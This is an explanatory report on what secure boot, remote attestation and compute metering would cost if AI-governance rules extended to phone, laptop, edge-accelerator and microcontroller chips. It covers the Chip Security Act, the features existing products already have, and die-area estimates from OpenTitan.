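# The cost of secure governance hardware in phone, laptop and edge AI chips

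## What are governance features, and does any rule require them in low-end chips?

Hardware-based AI governance is a set of proposals for controlling AI development and use through the chips that do the computing. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors, which only a few companies design and even fewer can manufacture. Chips are also easier to count and inspect than software. The proposals would therefore give an outside party, such as a regulator or treaty inspectors, a way to check what a chip runs or limit how much it computes. The functions that recur in these proposals are secure boot, remote attestation and metering. Engineers developed the first two long ago for commercial reasons, mostly to keep malicious software off devices and to protect payments and copyrighted films. All three become *governance features* when a chip must carry them so that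 someone other than its maker or owner can check or limit its use.

Nearly all of these proposals concern data-centre accelerators, large processors that can sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. But phones, laptops and security cameras now run neural networks too, and a rule for every chip above a low performance threshold would cover their chips as well. The cost of such a rule depends on the hardware and software that make up the three functions.

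### From power-on to a signed report

The main chip of a phone is a *system-on-chip* (SoC), which combines processor cores, graphics and other functions on one piece of silicon. It usually includes a *neural processor* (NPU), which does the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. A much smaller block, the *root of trust*, holds the chip's keys and starts every later security check. It typically has its own small processor, memory that the other blocks cannot read, a cryptography circuit and a set of fuses, which are switches that the manufacturer burns at the factory and nobody can restore. The fuses store a secret unique to that chip and a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key.

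When the phone powers on, it first runs boot code from read-only memory inside the chip, which no later update can alter. This code loads the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and checks its digital signature. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with the public key whose fingerprint is stored in the fuses. If a single bit of the firmware has changed, or if somebody else signed it, the check fails and the chip stops or enters a recovery mode. Otherwise, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. This chain of checks is called *secure boot*. A counter in the fuses often blocks older versions as well, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

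Secure boot alone gives a regulator no information, because it sends nothing off the chip. If the design is sound and the private key is safe, the chip runs only firmware approved by the key's holder, which in a phone is a company. A government that wanted chips to refuse firmware it had not approved would need its own key or power over the company that has one.

For a distant party to find out what happened during start-up, the chip has to keep a record. As each piece of firmware loads, the root of trust computes its hash, a short number that changes completely if any bit of the input changes, and folds it into a register that software cannot overwrite:

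new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the firmware just loaded)

When loading finishes, the register holds one number that depends on every piece of firmware and the order in which the pieces loaded. Malicious code that loads late cannot erase the record that it loaded, because the register accepts only additions.

*Remote attestation* lets a regulator check that number from a distance. The regulator's server sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns a statement containing the random number, the register value and the chip's identity, signed with a private key that no other chip has. The server uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out a replayed answer, and looks up the register value in a list of known firmware. The regulator then knows that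 a particular, genuine chip started with a particular firmware build, but not where the chip is, who is using it or for what. If a phone doesn't answer, the regulator also can't easily tell whether it has been smuggled or is sitting unused in a drawer.

*Metering* uses a counter in or near the NPU to record how many operations it performs, and the root of trust includes the reading in the signed statement. An NPU running at a full speed of 40 trillion operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10^18 of them in a day, so two readings a day apart are enough to tell a busy chip from an idle one. The total alone does not show whether the chip was training a model or sharpening photographs. The same counter can also be used to enforce a cap, if the firmware stops sending work to the NPU once the count reaches a licensed amount. Metering depends on the earlier steps, because anyone who replaces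 the firmware that reads the counter can make it report any number. Metering designs differ widely in where they count operations and in how hard they are to fool.

A root of trust that satisfies a phone maker may not satisfy a treaty inspector. Commercial security mostly protects a device's owner from strangers, whereas governance hardware has to resist the owner, who has the chip in hand and plenty of time to attack it. In *Part III* of a series that the British funding agency ARIA commissioned on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect existing commercial designs to fall short for this reason. The makers of these designs typically prepare for weaker attackers, put speed to market ahead of security testing, and sell to buyers who can't easily judge the result. The security block may also depend so heavily on the rest of a company's proprietary chip that a government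 could hardly order other companies to copy the block alone. Aarne and Petrie think that open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could avoid many of these problems. A cost estimate therefore can't assume that a chip with secure boot already has a version that a regulator would accept.

### Four kinds of low-end chip, and a common score

"Low-end" here is relative to data-centre chips and covers a wide range. *Phone SoCs* are dense, expensive chips that a few firms, such as Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, ship in very large numbers. *Laptop processors* are similar but can use more electrical power, and many recent ones include a neural processor. *Edge accelerators* run AI models inside cameras, robots, cars and factory machines. Examples include Nvidia's Jetson modules, chips from the Israeli company Hailo and products from many smaller vendors. At the bottom of the range are *very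 cheap chips with a small neural unit*, microcontrollers that may sell for a few dollars and that detect a wake word or monitor a motor for odd vibrations. An extra dollar would barely affect the price of a laptop processor but could make a microcontroller unprofitable.

A rule that covered such different things would need a common measure of performance. US export controls have one, *total processing performance* (TPP):

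TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Vendors count both when they advertise TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, so in practice TPP is TOPS times bit length. The calculation must use the dense rate, not the doubled figure that some vendors advertise, which the chip reaches only when half of the numbers are zeros it can skip.

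An NPU that performs 40 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second therefore scores 40 × 8 = 320, while the best-known export-control threshold is 4,800. If the 40 trillion includes operations skipped because they involve zeros, the score is 160. For a chip that works at several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest score. It also adds up all the processing units on the chip, so an SoC's score includes its graphics block as well as its NPU.

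TPP measures a chip's speed, regardless of how much the chip is used. It could therefore be used to set the *cutoff*, the performance level above which a chip would have to have governance features.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The closest US measure to a mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China and other places under a US arms embargo. Representative Huizenga (2026) offered the version of 28 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that leave the country or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern.

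That term is looser than it sounds. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the first version of the bill, defined it as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. The June text keeps the phrase and adds examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or by another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
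- a location check by "ping" from a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the product

"Attestation" in this list means a company's statement about its inventory, so an exporter could comply with staff and a spreadsheet, without any chip signing anything. The ping check does involve the chip. A server at a known location sends a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer, which requires something like the attestation key described above. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. An answer within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. The June text does not require counting computation or refusing unapproved firmware.

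Critics have noticed how much the list leaves to choice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections are one of about four options, that the Commerce Department picks among them, and that a customer who can foresee "periodic" visits has time to move the chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise and read the March 2026 committee version, but the June version has the same wording on audits.

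The Act defines the products it covers by their export class, the code US rules use to sort goods that may need a licence. Class 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, 4A090 the computers and boards that contain them, and 5A002.z products with encryption functions that reach the same performance. The June text names these classes, the related ".z" classes and anything functionally equivalent. Phone chips score well below the threshold for any of them. Huizenga's text also excludes central processing units, network switches and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", so even a gaming graphics card fast enough for class 3A090 would fall outside the definition. The Secretary must keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

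The limit on hardware is weaker. Under the June text, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware. The same clause covers kill switches, geofencing and any requirement on products inside the United States. It does not forbid hardware changes, so on its face the Secretary could still choose a mechanism that needs new circuitry, perhaps among the "enhancements" that the Act would allow the department to require some years later. This is unlikely in the first rule, which must rely on techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, because a new circuit takes years to reach the market.

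The Act also requires the Secretary to report to Congress, within 210 days of enactment, on an assessment that includes the potential costs of the mechanisms. Within two years, and then annually for three more, a fuller study must cover the cost of each method, its effect on the chip's performance, the new vulnerabilities it might introduce, and what an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If the bill becomes law before the end of 2026, the first report is due by the end of July 2027. That report will concern data-centre products, and probably mechanisms that don't change the silicon, so it will be of little help in estimating the cost of a root of trust for a camera chip.

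By early December 2026 the Act was close to passage. Members introduced it as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, and a committee voted 42 to 0 in its favour on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version was stalled. In November, scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with China gave the chip bills new momentum, and lawmakers circulated revised wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Republican speaker and the leader of the House Democrats both supported putting chip restrictions into the final defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach the Act to that bill, according to unnamed people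 cited by Eastland in *Business Standard*.

It is unconfirmed whether the final text keeps both limits, because congressional leaders had not released it when Eastland wrote. Her sources spoke of "minimal changes" to the chip bills, and she describes the Act as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad, which fits the June version well. The limits therefore probably survive, although the November revisions superseded the June wording. Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track where its processors are, which needs no new hardware.

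A mandate for governance features in phone, laptop or edge chips is therefore hypothetical. The Chip Security Act would not create one even if Congress dropped both limits, because the export classes it covers start above these chips and a warehouse audit could satisfy it without any feature in the chip.

### Every chip above a line, or chosen chips

The idea of a wider mandate comes from proposals that aim to do more than catch smugglers. Aarne and Petrie discuss *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, in which a separate security processor on the device, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, produces verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. States could use such devices to enforce an agreement on training or deploying the most capable models. An international body would then have to decide which chips are "AI-relevant" and what oversight each kind needs.

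Governance features could be built into every chip above a technical cutoff. A cutoff based on a number from the data sheet leaves little room for dispute, and buyers gain nothing by choosing a product with a different label. Designers can still make chips that fall just below the cutoff. Aarne and Petrie accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect but consider them feasible, and want the parties to monitor and renegotiate them.

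Governance features could instead go into selected chips only. The Chip Security Act selects chips by purpose, based on how they are designed and marketed, and would also let the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and buyer. An agreement might equip only the chips in declared data centres. Selection reduces the number of chips to equip and puts the features in products expensive enough to absorb their cost. But it leaves other chips unequipped, and one attack that worries Aarne and Petrie is somebody building a cluster from a stockpile of these legal chips to train a forbidden model.

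How much that matters depends on the agreement's aim. If the agreement covers what particular companies do with particular machines, chips elsewhere are irrelevant. If it is a worldwide limit on training, they are a loophole, and Aarne and Petrie think that most real policy goals need some assurance that everybody complies. Even so, they don't propose a very low cutoff. They would aim the system at "(a subset of) the most powerful, AI-relevant chips". They expect malicious actors to get hold of small amounts of computing power outside it, but think this would probably not stop it from governing the most powerful models. They suggest that consumer graphics chips could "likely be exempted". A high-end graphics card is many times faster than the NPU in a phone, so anyone who would exempt the card has little reason to put governance features in the phone. The answer is still provisional, since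 the parties expect to renegotiate the threshold and could lower it.

The choice also affects how many chips inspectors would have to test. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If an attacker slips n compromised chips into production and inspectors sample at a rate p, the chance that they pick at least one compromised chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 compromised chips and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63 per cent. It does not depend on total output, but the number of tests rises with output, from 1,000 for a run of a million accelerators to a million for a billion phone chips.

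Inspectors could test a smaller share of phone chips than of accelerators, because an attacker needs more phone chips for the same computing power. If fifty phone chips match one accelerator, testing one phone chip in 50,000 gives inspectors the same 63 per cent chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 50,000. A billion phone chips would then need 20,000 tests. That is still twenty times as many as the accelerators need, for chips that sell for a small fraction of the price.

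Price is also a more direct reason not to set a low cutoff. Aarne and Petrie consider a design in which rival blocs each supply a security processor, and remark that an increase in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would not be fatal to the proposal. The percentages are only illustrations, and they rest on the hope that security stays cheap relative to the AI chip it guards. Five per cent of the price is $1,500 on a $30,000 accelerator but 25 cents on a $5 microcontroller, which also needs keys, boot code and a circuit to check signatures.

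## Which of these features do phones, laptops and cheap edge chips already have?

A mandate costs much less if the chip already contains the hardware. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report mainly about data-centre chips, AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features that governance would require. Its examples include the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised apps, and multiplayer games that use a security module in the PC to stop cheating. The claim is largely right for phones and laptops. Edge accelerators and microcontrollers often have the circuits too, but the company that builds the camera or motor controller usually has to switch them on. In all four groups, the existing features mainly verify software on the main processor, and someone checking remotely learns little or nothing from them about the neural processor.

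### Phones

Apple's root of trust is the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the SoC. According to the device list in Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, every iPhone since the 5s has one, as does every Mac with an Apple-designed processor. Since the A9 chip, each enclave has generated its own unique secret during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever have a copy.

Apple also designs the enclave to resist attackers who have the phone in their hands. Attackers commonly make a chip skip a security check by briefly disturbing its voltage or clock. Monitoring circuits stop the enclave until the next reset if its voltage or clock leaves the normal range. The enclave's encryption circuit resists attempts to work out a key from small variations in power use. But an owner who wanted to hide the neural processor's work might not need to break into the enclave.

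Android phones come from many manufacturers, so their hardware varies. They have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated mode of the main processor that runs its own small operating system, which Android cannot access. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes the TEE as "globally available on Android". Some phones also have StrongBox, which keeps keys in a separate tamper-resistant chip that has passed an independent security evaluation.

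Google's Android Open Source Project also publishes rules that manufacturers must meet. Its *Android 15* rules require handheld devices to support attestation with a signing key that secure hardware protects. An older set, *9.10. Device Integrity*, already required verified boot, Android's form of secure boot, to start from an unchangeable key in hardware.

Qualcomm has put a separate secure processor in its high-end Snapdragon chips since 2018, alongside a TEE that uses Arm's TrustZone. Samsung introduced Knox Vault, which has its own processor and memory, with the Galaxy S21 in 2021. MediaTek's chips provide a TrustZone TEE, and a manufacturer that wants StrongBox can add a separate secure chip. A cheap phone may have only the TEE, in which case its security code shares a processor with ordinary apps.

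iPhones load only operating-system software from Apple, as Apple (2026) explains in its security guide. Many Android phones let the owner unlock the start-up software and install another operating system. Such a phone still starts, but its attestations reveal the change: one field shows whether the device is locked, and another gives the boot state as verified, self-signed, unverified or failed. That would satisfy a regulator who only wanted to know about unapproved software. A regulator who wanted phones to refuse it would have to make manufacturers remove the unlocking option.

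### Laptops and the Windows 11 requirement

A Windows PC usually keeps its keys and start-up record in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a standardised component with the kind of hash registers and signed statements that remote attestation needs. The TPM can be a separate chip on the circuit board, but more often it is firmware running on a security processor inside the main chip or its chipset. Intel calls this processor the Converged Security and Management Engine, and AMD uses a small Arm core that it calls the Secure Processor. Both companies offered firmware TPMs in consumer products by the mid-2010s, although many PC makers shipped them switched off.

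Microsoft made TPMs standard in two steps. From July 2016, new Windows 10 PCs generally needed an enabled TPM 2.0. Windows 11, released in October 2021, extended the requirement to PCs people already owned. It officially requires TPM 2.0, start-up firmware capable of secure boot, and a processor on Microsoft's list, which begins roughly with the Intel and AMD models of 2017 and 2018.

Some owners of older PCs only had to turn on the firmware TPM in a set-up menu to meet Windows 11's TPM requirement. Others had a working TPM 2.0 but were excluded because their processor was slightly too old for Microsoft's list of supported processors. When Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, owners of excluded PCs could enrol for a limited period of extra security updates, install another operating system or buy a new computer. Some users bypassed the installer's checks, and for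 a time Microsoft published a setting that relaxed them.

This is the nearest thing to a precedent for a governance mandate on consumer chips, but it is only partly encouraging. Microsoft controlled the operating system that most PC buyers wanted, and it gave manufacturers five years of notice before applying the requirement to machines already in use. Above all, most of the necessary hardware already existed. A mandate to meter neural processors would start without that advantage, because the chips don't have a counter that could be switched on in a set-up menu.

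Some newer laptops also have Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed and that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build into some of their chips. It can act as the TPM, and Microsoft can update its firmware through Windows Update. Pluton first appeared in AMD's Ryzen 6000 laptop chips in 2022. Microsoft later announced that it would be turned on in all Copilot+ PCs, a label reserved for machines whose NPU performs at least 40 trillion operations per second (a TPP of about 320). The Windows laptops with the fastest NPUs therefore already have a modern root of trust.

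On most PCs, the owner can turn secure boot off or add their own key, which changes the TPM's record. A Mac owner can also choose a weaker secure-boot setting. Macs can attest their secure-boot status, so an employer's management service can detect this choice but not prevent it.

### Cameras, robots and industrial devices

Edge accelerators are sold as components, so the company that builds them into a device holds the keys. Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, which go into robots and industrial machines, support secure boot, but Nvidia leaves the fuses for the key's fingerprint blank. To use secure boot, the device maker has to generate a key, burn its fingerprint into each module and sign its own firmware. Nvidia also provides software for a firmware TPM, which lets a Jetson produce attestations, but only if the device maker sets it up.

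The RK3588, an SoC from the Chinese company Rockchip, has a neural processor that performs about 6 trillion operations per second. It supports TrustZone and secure boot, but the hobbyist and development boards that use it normally ship with secure boot off. Ambarella, which designs chips for security cameras and cars, also advertises secure boot, TrustZone and one-time-programmable memory for keys. Two cameras with the same Ambarella chip can still differ in whether they run unsigned software, depending on whether secure boot is turned on.

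Hailo's Hailo-8 is a separate accelerator that plugs into a host computer and performs 26 trillion operations per second. In the usual design, the host sends it firmware over the bus at every start. The firmware file has room for a secure-boot certificate, which suggests that the accelerator can check a signature. Hailo does not advertise remote attestation for the chip. Attestation from the host's TPM would not be a substitute, because it could confirm which file the host sent but not the identity of the chip that received it.

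This arrangement is awkward for a regulator. Nvidia cannot vouch for the firmware in every Jetson, as Apple can for every iPhone, because thousands of device makers may hold the keys or may never have created any. A rule that made chip vendors burn their own keys into the chips would solve this, but device makers could then no longer change low-level firmware without the vendor's signature, and many of them buy these modules because they can make such changes.

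### Microcontrollers

Security hardware is more common in the cheapest edge chips than one would expect from their prices. The ESP32-S3, a wireless chip from the Chinese company Espressif with instructions that speed up small neural networks, supports secure boot and encrypted storage, but both are off until the product maker enables them by burning fuses on the chip. STMicroelectronics' STM32N6, launched in 2024, has secure boot, TrustZone and a neural-network accelerator. The accelerator performs about 0.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4.8, one-thousandth of the best-known export threshold. Analog Devices lists secure boot as an option for the MAX78000, another microcontroller with a neural-network accelerator, so not every MAX78000 has it.

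Some chips lack a root of trust. The RP2040, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller from 2021 that costs about a dollar, has no secure boot and no fuses in which a product maker could store a key. It has no neural unit, but people run small neural networks on its ordinary cores. A firmware update can't add secure boot, because the first code to run has nothing to check signatures against. Raspberry Pi added secure boot and one-time-programmable memory in the RP2040's successor, the RP2350, in 2024.

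Attestation is rarer than secure boot in this group. Arm has defined a standard signed statement for microcontrollers, and open-source firmware can produce it on chips that have a suitable key. But a regulator would also need a way to reach the device. A sensor that detects worn bearings may send one bit to a factory controller and have no internet connection of its own. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act won't connect such devices, but it may lead more manufacturers to turn on the features they have already paid for.

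### The neural processor's firmware

A regulator would want much more than a sound operating system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computation used, the configuration of the training cluster and its location as properties that hardware could report verifiably. A count of computation is only as trustworthy as the firmware that produces it, and in a phone or laptop that may be the NPU's own firmware, which is separate from the operating system.

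The iPhone comes closest to measuring the firmware of its neural processor, the Neural Engine. According to Apple's *Attestation process security*, the Secure Enclave signs hashes of its own firmware and of two manifests (lists of software components), which together contain measurements of all the other firmware that goes with the device or the operating system. Apple does not name the Neural Engine here, but the measurements probably include its firmware. Asahi Linux, a volunteer project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, mentions a Neural Engine firmware file in Apple's Image4 family of formats, which the manifests also use. Apple's *Operating system integrity* adds that the start-up software loads each coprocessor's firmware into protected memory and then locks the settings, to keep later software from modifying it.

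The phone sends its signed statement to Apple's servers, which compare the hashes with Apple's build records and issue a certificate containing only the values they could confirm, such as a version number. The certificate usually goes to an employer's device-management service, and no outside party sees the hashes. A regulator that received the certificate could infer the Neural Engine's firmware from the iOS version, but only by trusting Apple's records.

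Android's attestation format is easier to inspect. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines fields for the boot state, for the patch levels of the operating system, vendor software and boot image, and for the app that owns the key. It has no field for a neural processor (NPU). It includes a hash that covers all the data that verified boot protects, according to attestation.app, a service for checking Android phones. Whether the hash covers the NPU's firmware depends on where the phone maker stores that firmware.

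On Snapdragon phones, code in the TEE checks the signature on the firmware of Qualcomm's NPU, the Hexagon processor, before letting the processor start. This is secure boot for the NPU, but it gives a remote party no evidence unless the phone also adds the firmware's hash to the attested record. A manufacturer can't add a field for the hash, because the format allows no extra fields and Android's compatibility tests check that the certificate's content is exactly as defined. Google would have to revise the format, as it has done several times for other purposes.

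On a Windows laptop, the TPM mainly records the start-up sequence, but the driver typically loads the NPU's firmware after Windows is running. AMD's Linux driver has the Secure Processor check the firmware's signature before the NPU starts, but the standard start-up record would not show which version passed. Jetson modules have a similar gap because the operating system loads the firmware for their dedicated deep-learning accelerator from ordinary storage. The robot maker would have to extend the start-up measurements to cover it.

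The open-source Linux driver for Rockchip's neural processor (NPU) loads no firmware onto it. The driver runs on the main processor and writes commands directly into the NPU's registers. Instead of NPU firmware, a security check would have to measure the driver and anything else that can access those registers.

Small microcontrollers do better here than phones because their application, drivers and often the neural network sit in a single image in memory. If the maker has turned on secure boot, one signature covers that whole image, including any model in it.

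### Its work, and its identity over time

None of the vendors discussed here advertises a tamper-resistant count of NPU operations. Windows Task Manager shows NPU activity, and Intel's Linux driver reports how long the NPU has been busy. Multiplying busy time by peak speed gives an upper limit on how much computation the NPU has done. But the operating system supplies these readings, so an owner who controls it can change them.

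Some phones already have security hardware that covers the neural processor (NPU). Since the A14 and M1 chips, Apple has used a secure mode of its Neural Engine to process face data. A hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary tasks and those of the Secure Enclave, and clears its state each time. *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, describes an unnamed smartphone vendor's design that uses one bit in the NPU's memory controller to move the whole processor into the secure world. It gives the performance loss from such coarse protection as 10 to 20 per cent. Both designs protect face data and other secrets from untrusted software. Neither counts operations, although a controller that already switches the processor between tasks would be a natural place to put a counter.

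Metering would also need a stable identity, because a regulator has to know that two readings came from the same chip. Android's attestation system is designed to prevent that kind of tracking. Google says that at least 100,000 devices shared each attestation key under its older system. In the newer one, each phone gets app-specific certificates and rotates its keys, currently every 14 days. Android can also attest a phone's serial number or network identifier, which could provide a stable identity, but using these routinely would undo a privacy protection that Google promotes.

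Android's newer system would make it easier for someone other than Google to act as the certifying authority. The phone's secure chip contains no address or certificate tied to Google, and ordinary Android software decides which server receives the chip's request. A regulator could in principle run its own server if manufacturers gave it their chips' public keys. Apple's process doesn't allow this, since only Apple's servers hold the manufacturing and build records.

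Like Aarne and Petrie, CNAS considers commercial security hardware too weak for governance without further hardening. In the table, "partly present" means only some products have the feature or the device maker must activate it. "Absent" under metering means the product has no tamper-resistant count, even if the operating system displays a usage figure.

| Product group | Root of trust | Secure boot | Remote attestation | NPU firmware in the attested record | Metering of NPU work |
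|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone SoCs | Present | Present; many Android owners can unlock it | Present, for the operating system and apps | Partly present: probable on iPhones, varies on Android | Absent |
| Laptop processors | Present in recent models | Present; owners can usually weaken it | Present, through a TPM, Pluton or the Secure Enclave | Partly present: probable on Macs, not standard on Windows PCs | Absent |
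| Edge accelerators | Partly present | Partly present; the device maker usually activates it | Partly present | Absent by default | Absent |
| Microcontrollers with AI functions | Partly present | Partly present; off by default on many chips | Partly present, but rare | Partly present, where the chip can attest its whole image | Absent |

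## How much die area do secure boot and a root of trust take?

Chip makers pay for silicon by the wafer, so a larger *die* (the piece of silicon inside a chip's package) costs more. Basic secure boot takes perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 mm², which costs less than a cent. A full root of trust, which can also attest and resist tampering, takes roughly 0.5 to 2 mm² in the designs with public figures, or about 7 to 25 cents of silicon. That is a small addition to a phone chip, but it would enlarge a small camera chip by up to a sixth.

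Most phones and laptops already have a root of trust, so they would need extra area only if a regulator rejected the existing block and required a second one beside it. Most of the new silicon would go into edge accelerators and microcontrollers.

### Which parts take the space

The most detailed public die-area figures come from OpenTitan, because anyone can download the design and measure it. lowRISC, a British non-profit company, manages the project. OpenTitan's *Earl Grey* version is a complete security chip that sits beside the main processor, while *Darjeeling* is a block built into a larger chip.

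Engineers compare the size of circuits across manufacturing processes by counting *gate equivalents*. One gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate, a very simple logic gate. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024), generated by software from the design that March, gives Earl Grey's area as 4.35 million gate equivalents. The total had fallen to 4.10 million by OpenTitan's run of 2 May. The table groups the March figures by function.

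| Part of Earl Grey | Gate equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic engines | 1,015,000 | 23% |
| Main working memory | 740,000 | 17% |
| Pads that connect the chip to the circuit board | 551,000 | 13% |
| Fuses and their controller | 403,000 | 9% |
| Random-number source and distribution | 283,000 | 7% |
| Processor | 263,000 | 6% |
| Key manager and alarm handler | 166,000 | 4% |
| Flash controller, without the flash memory | 109,000 | 3% |
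| Boot memory | 63,000 | 1% |
| Tamper sensors, digital part only | 18,000 | under 1% |
| Serial ports, timers, internal wiring and other parts | 736,000 | 17% |

The total excludes the flash memory that holds the updatable firmware and the analogue circuits that detect abnormal voltage or temperature, both of which a finished chip needs. However, a block inside a larger chip would not need its own ring of pads and could omit many of the serial ports.

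The processor is a small part of the total, and most of its size comes from protection. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023), a paper on defending OpenTitan against deliberately induced faults, measured its bare processor core at 26,480 gate equivalents. The figure in the table is ten times as large, mainly because it includes a cache and a second copy of the core. Both copies run the same instructions, and the chip raises an alarm if their results differ, which may mean an attacker has disturbed one.

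Protecting cryptographic engines against attacks that measure power use also makes them larger. One such protection, *masking*, splits each secret number into two random-looking parts and calculates with them separately, which makes it harder to work out a key from variations in power use. lowRISC's *Security IP* lists masking for OpenTitan's AES encryption engine. OpenTitan's engine for SHA-3, a standard way to compute hashes, is also masked and takes 475,000 gate equivalents, compared with 33,000 for its unmasked engine for the older SHA-256 standard. Masking explains only part of this gap, because SHA-3 also works on a larger block of data.

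A company that fears only remote hackers could leave much of this out, but a governance feature also has to resist the chip's owner.

Secure boot alone needs far less area than a full root of trust. The main processor can check the signature itself, as it does in many microcontrollers, so the extra hardware is a boot memory, a few fuses for the key's fingerprint and perhaps a hash engine. In Earl Grey, the boot memory, the SHA-256 engine and the whole fuse store come to about 500,000 gate equivalents. On a 22 nm process (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer), one gate equivalent takes about 0.2 square micrometres. The three parts would take 0.10 mm², or 0.14 mm² if 30 per cent of the space is left for wiring. This is an overestimate, because Earl Grey has many more fuses than a key fingerprint requires.

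### OpenTitan inside a 22 nm chip

Gate counts are estimates made before anyone has laid out the chip. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a full layout of an SoC containing OpenTitan, for GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. The rest of the SoC resembles the chip of a small robot or drone, with a main processor that can run Linux, a cluster of eight small cores for machine learning and signal processing, and interfaces for a camera and other devices.

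The SoC measured 2.8 by 2.6 mm, or 7.28 mm², and OpenTitan was its largest part at 1.7 mm². These figures give a share of 23 per cent, although the paper says about 30 per cent. Ciani and colleagues had already shrunk OpenTitan as far as they could, and concluded that its size made integration into small designs "unfeasible" without further cuts.

The largest component was the flash controller, with about 35 per cent of OpenTitan's area, or 0.6 mm². Earl Grey normally keeps its updatable firmware in flash memory on the same die, but the researchers had no flash design for this process. They substituted SRAM, the fast memory that chips use for working data, and filled it from an external flash chip at every start. SRAM needs much more area per bit than flash, so the team cut the main storage from 2 MB to 64 KB to make it fit. This storage had two halves, so that an update could go into one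 while the old version stayed in the other. The team left six smaller storage areas at full size because reducing those was more complicated.

The engine that does the large-number arithmetic for public-key signatures took another 11 per cent, about 0.19 mm². Each of the other cryptographic engines took 3.9 per cent or less. The team also added a data-transfer engine and 32 KB of memory to speed up encryption. Together these took less than 5 per cent, and secure boot does not need them.

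Ciani and colleagues suggest shrinking the block by reducing the emulated flash and removing the large-number engine. Secure boot would still work without the engine because the processor can check RSA signatures, a common type, in software, though start-up would be slower. Removing the engine and half of the flash controller's area would shrink the block to about 1.2 mm². Removing the whole flash controller would leave about 0.9 mm², but the firmware would then have to be stored elsewhere on the chip.

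Other omissions make 1.7 mm² an underestimate of the area a governance feature would need. The prototype has no analogue tamper sensors. It generates random numbers with a simple digital circuit whose output an attacker could predict, whereas a product would use a physical noise source. It also uses fixed memory instead of fuses, so every chip from the same production run would contain the same keys. The chip could still reject unsigned firmware, but it could not prove which individual chip it was, as remote attestation requires.

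Including the fuses would add only about 0.06 mm² at 22 nm, converted from OpenTitan's count for the fuse store. The analogue parts are harder to estimate. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan* page, anyone who builds a chip from the design must obtain the sensors, the noise source and the memories separately, usually as proprietary designs from a foundry or another supplier. Their size depends on the supplier and the process.

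The two sources agree reasonably well. Without its pads and sensor interface, Earl Grey has 3.78 million gate equivalents, or about 1.1 mm² at 22 nm with the same allowance for wiring. The layout without its flash controller is also about 1.1 mm². The match is partly luck, because the two designs differ in several details and because memory converts into gate equivalents less reliably than logic does. Still, the agreement makes a large error in either figure unlikely.

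### Smaller and newer designs

Caliptra, a root of trust built into data-centre chips, began in 2022 as a joint project of Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia. It originally did less than OpenTitan. It gave the chip an identity, measured its firmware and signed the result, but left updates and recovery to the rest of the chip. *Caliptra*, an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, quotes an engineer on the project as saying that this narrower scope kept the area "well under 1mm2" on a 7 nm process.

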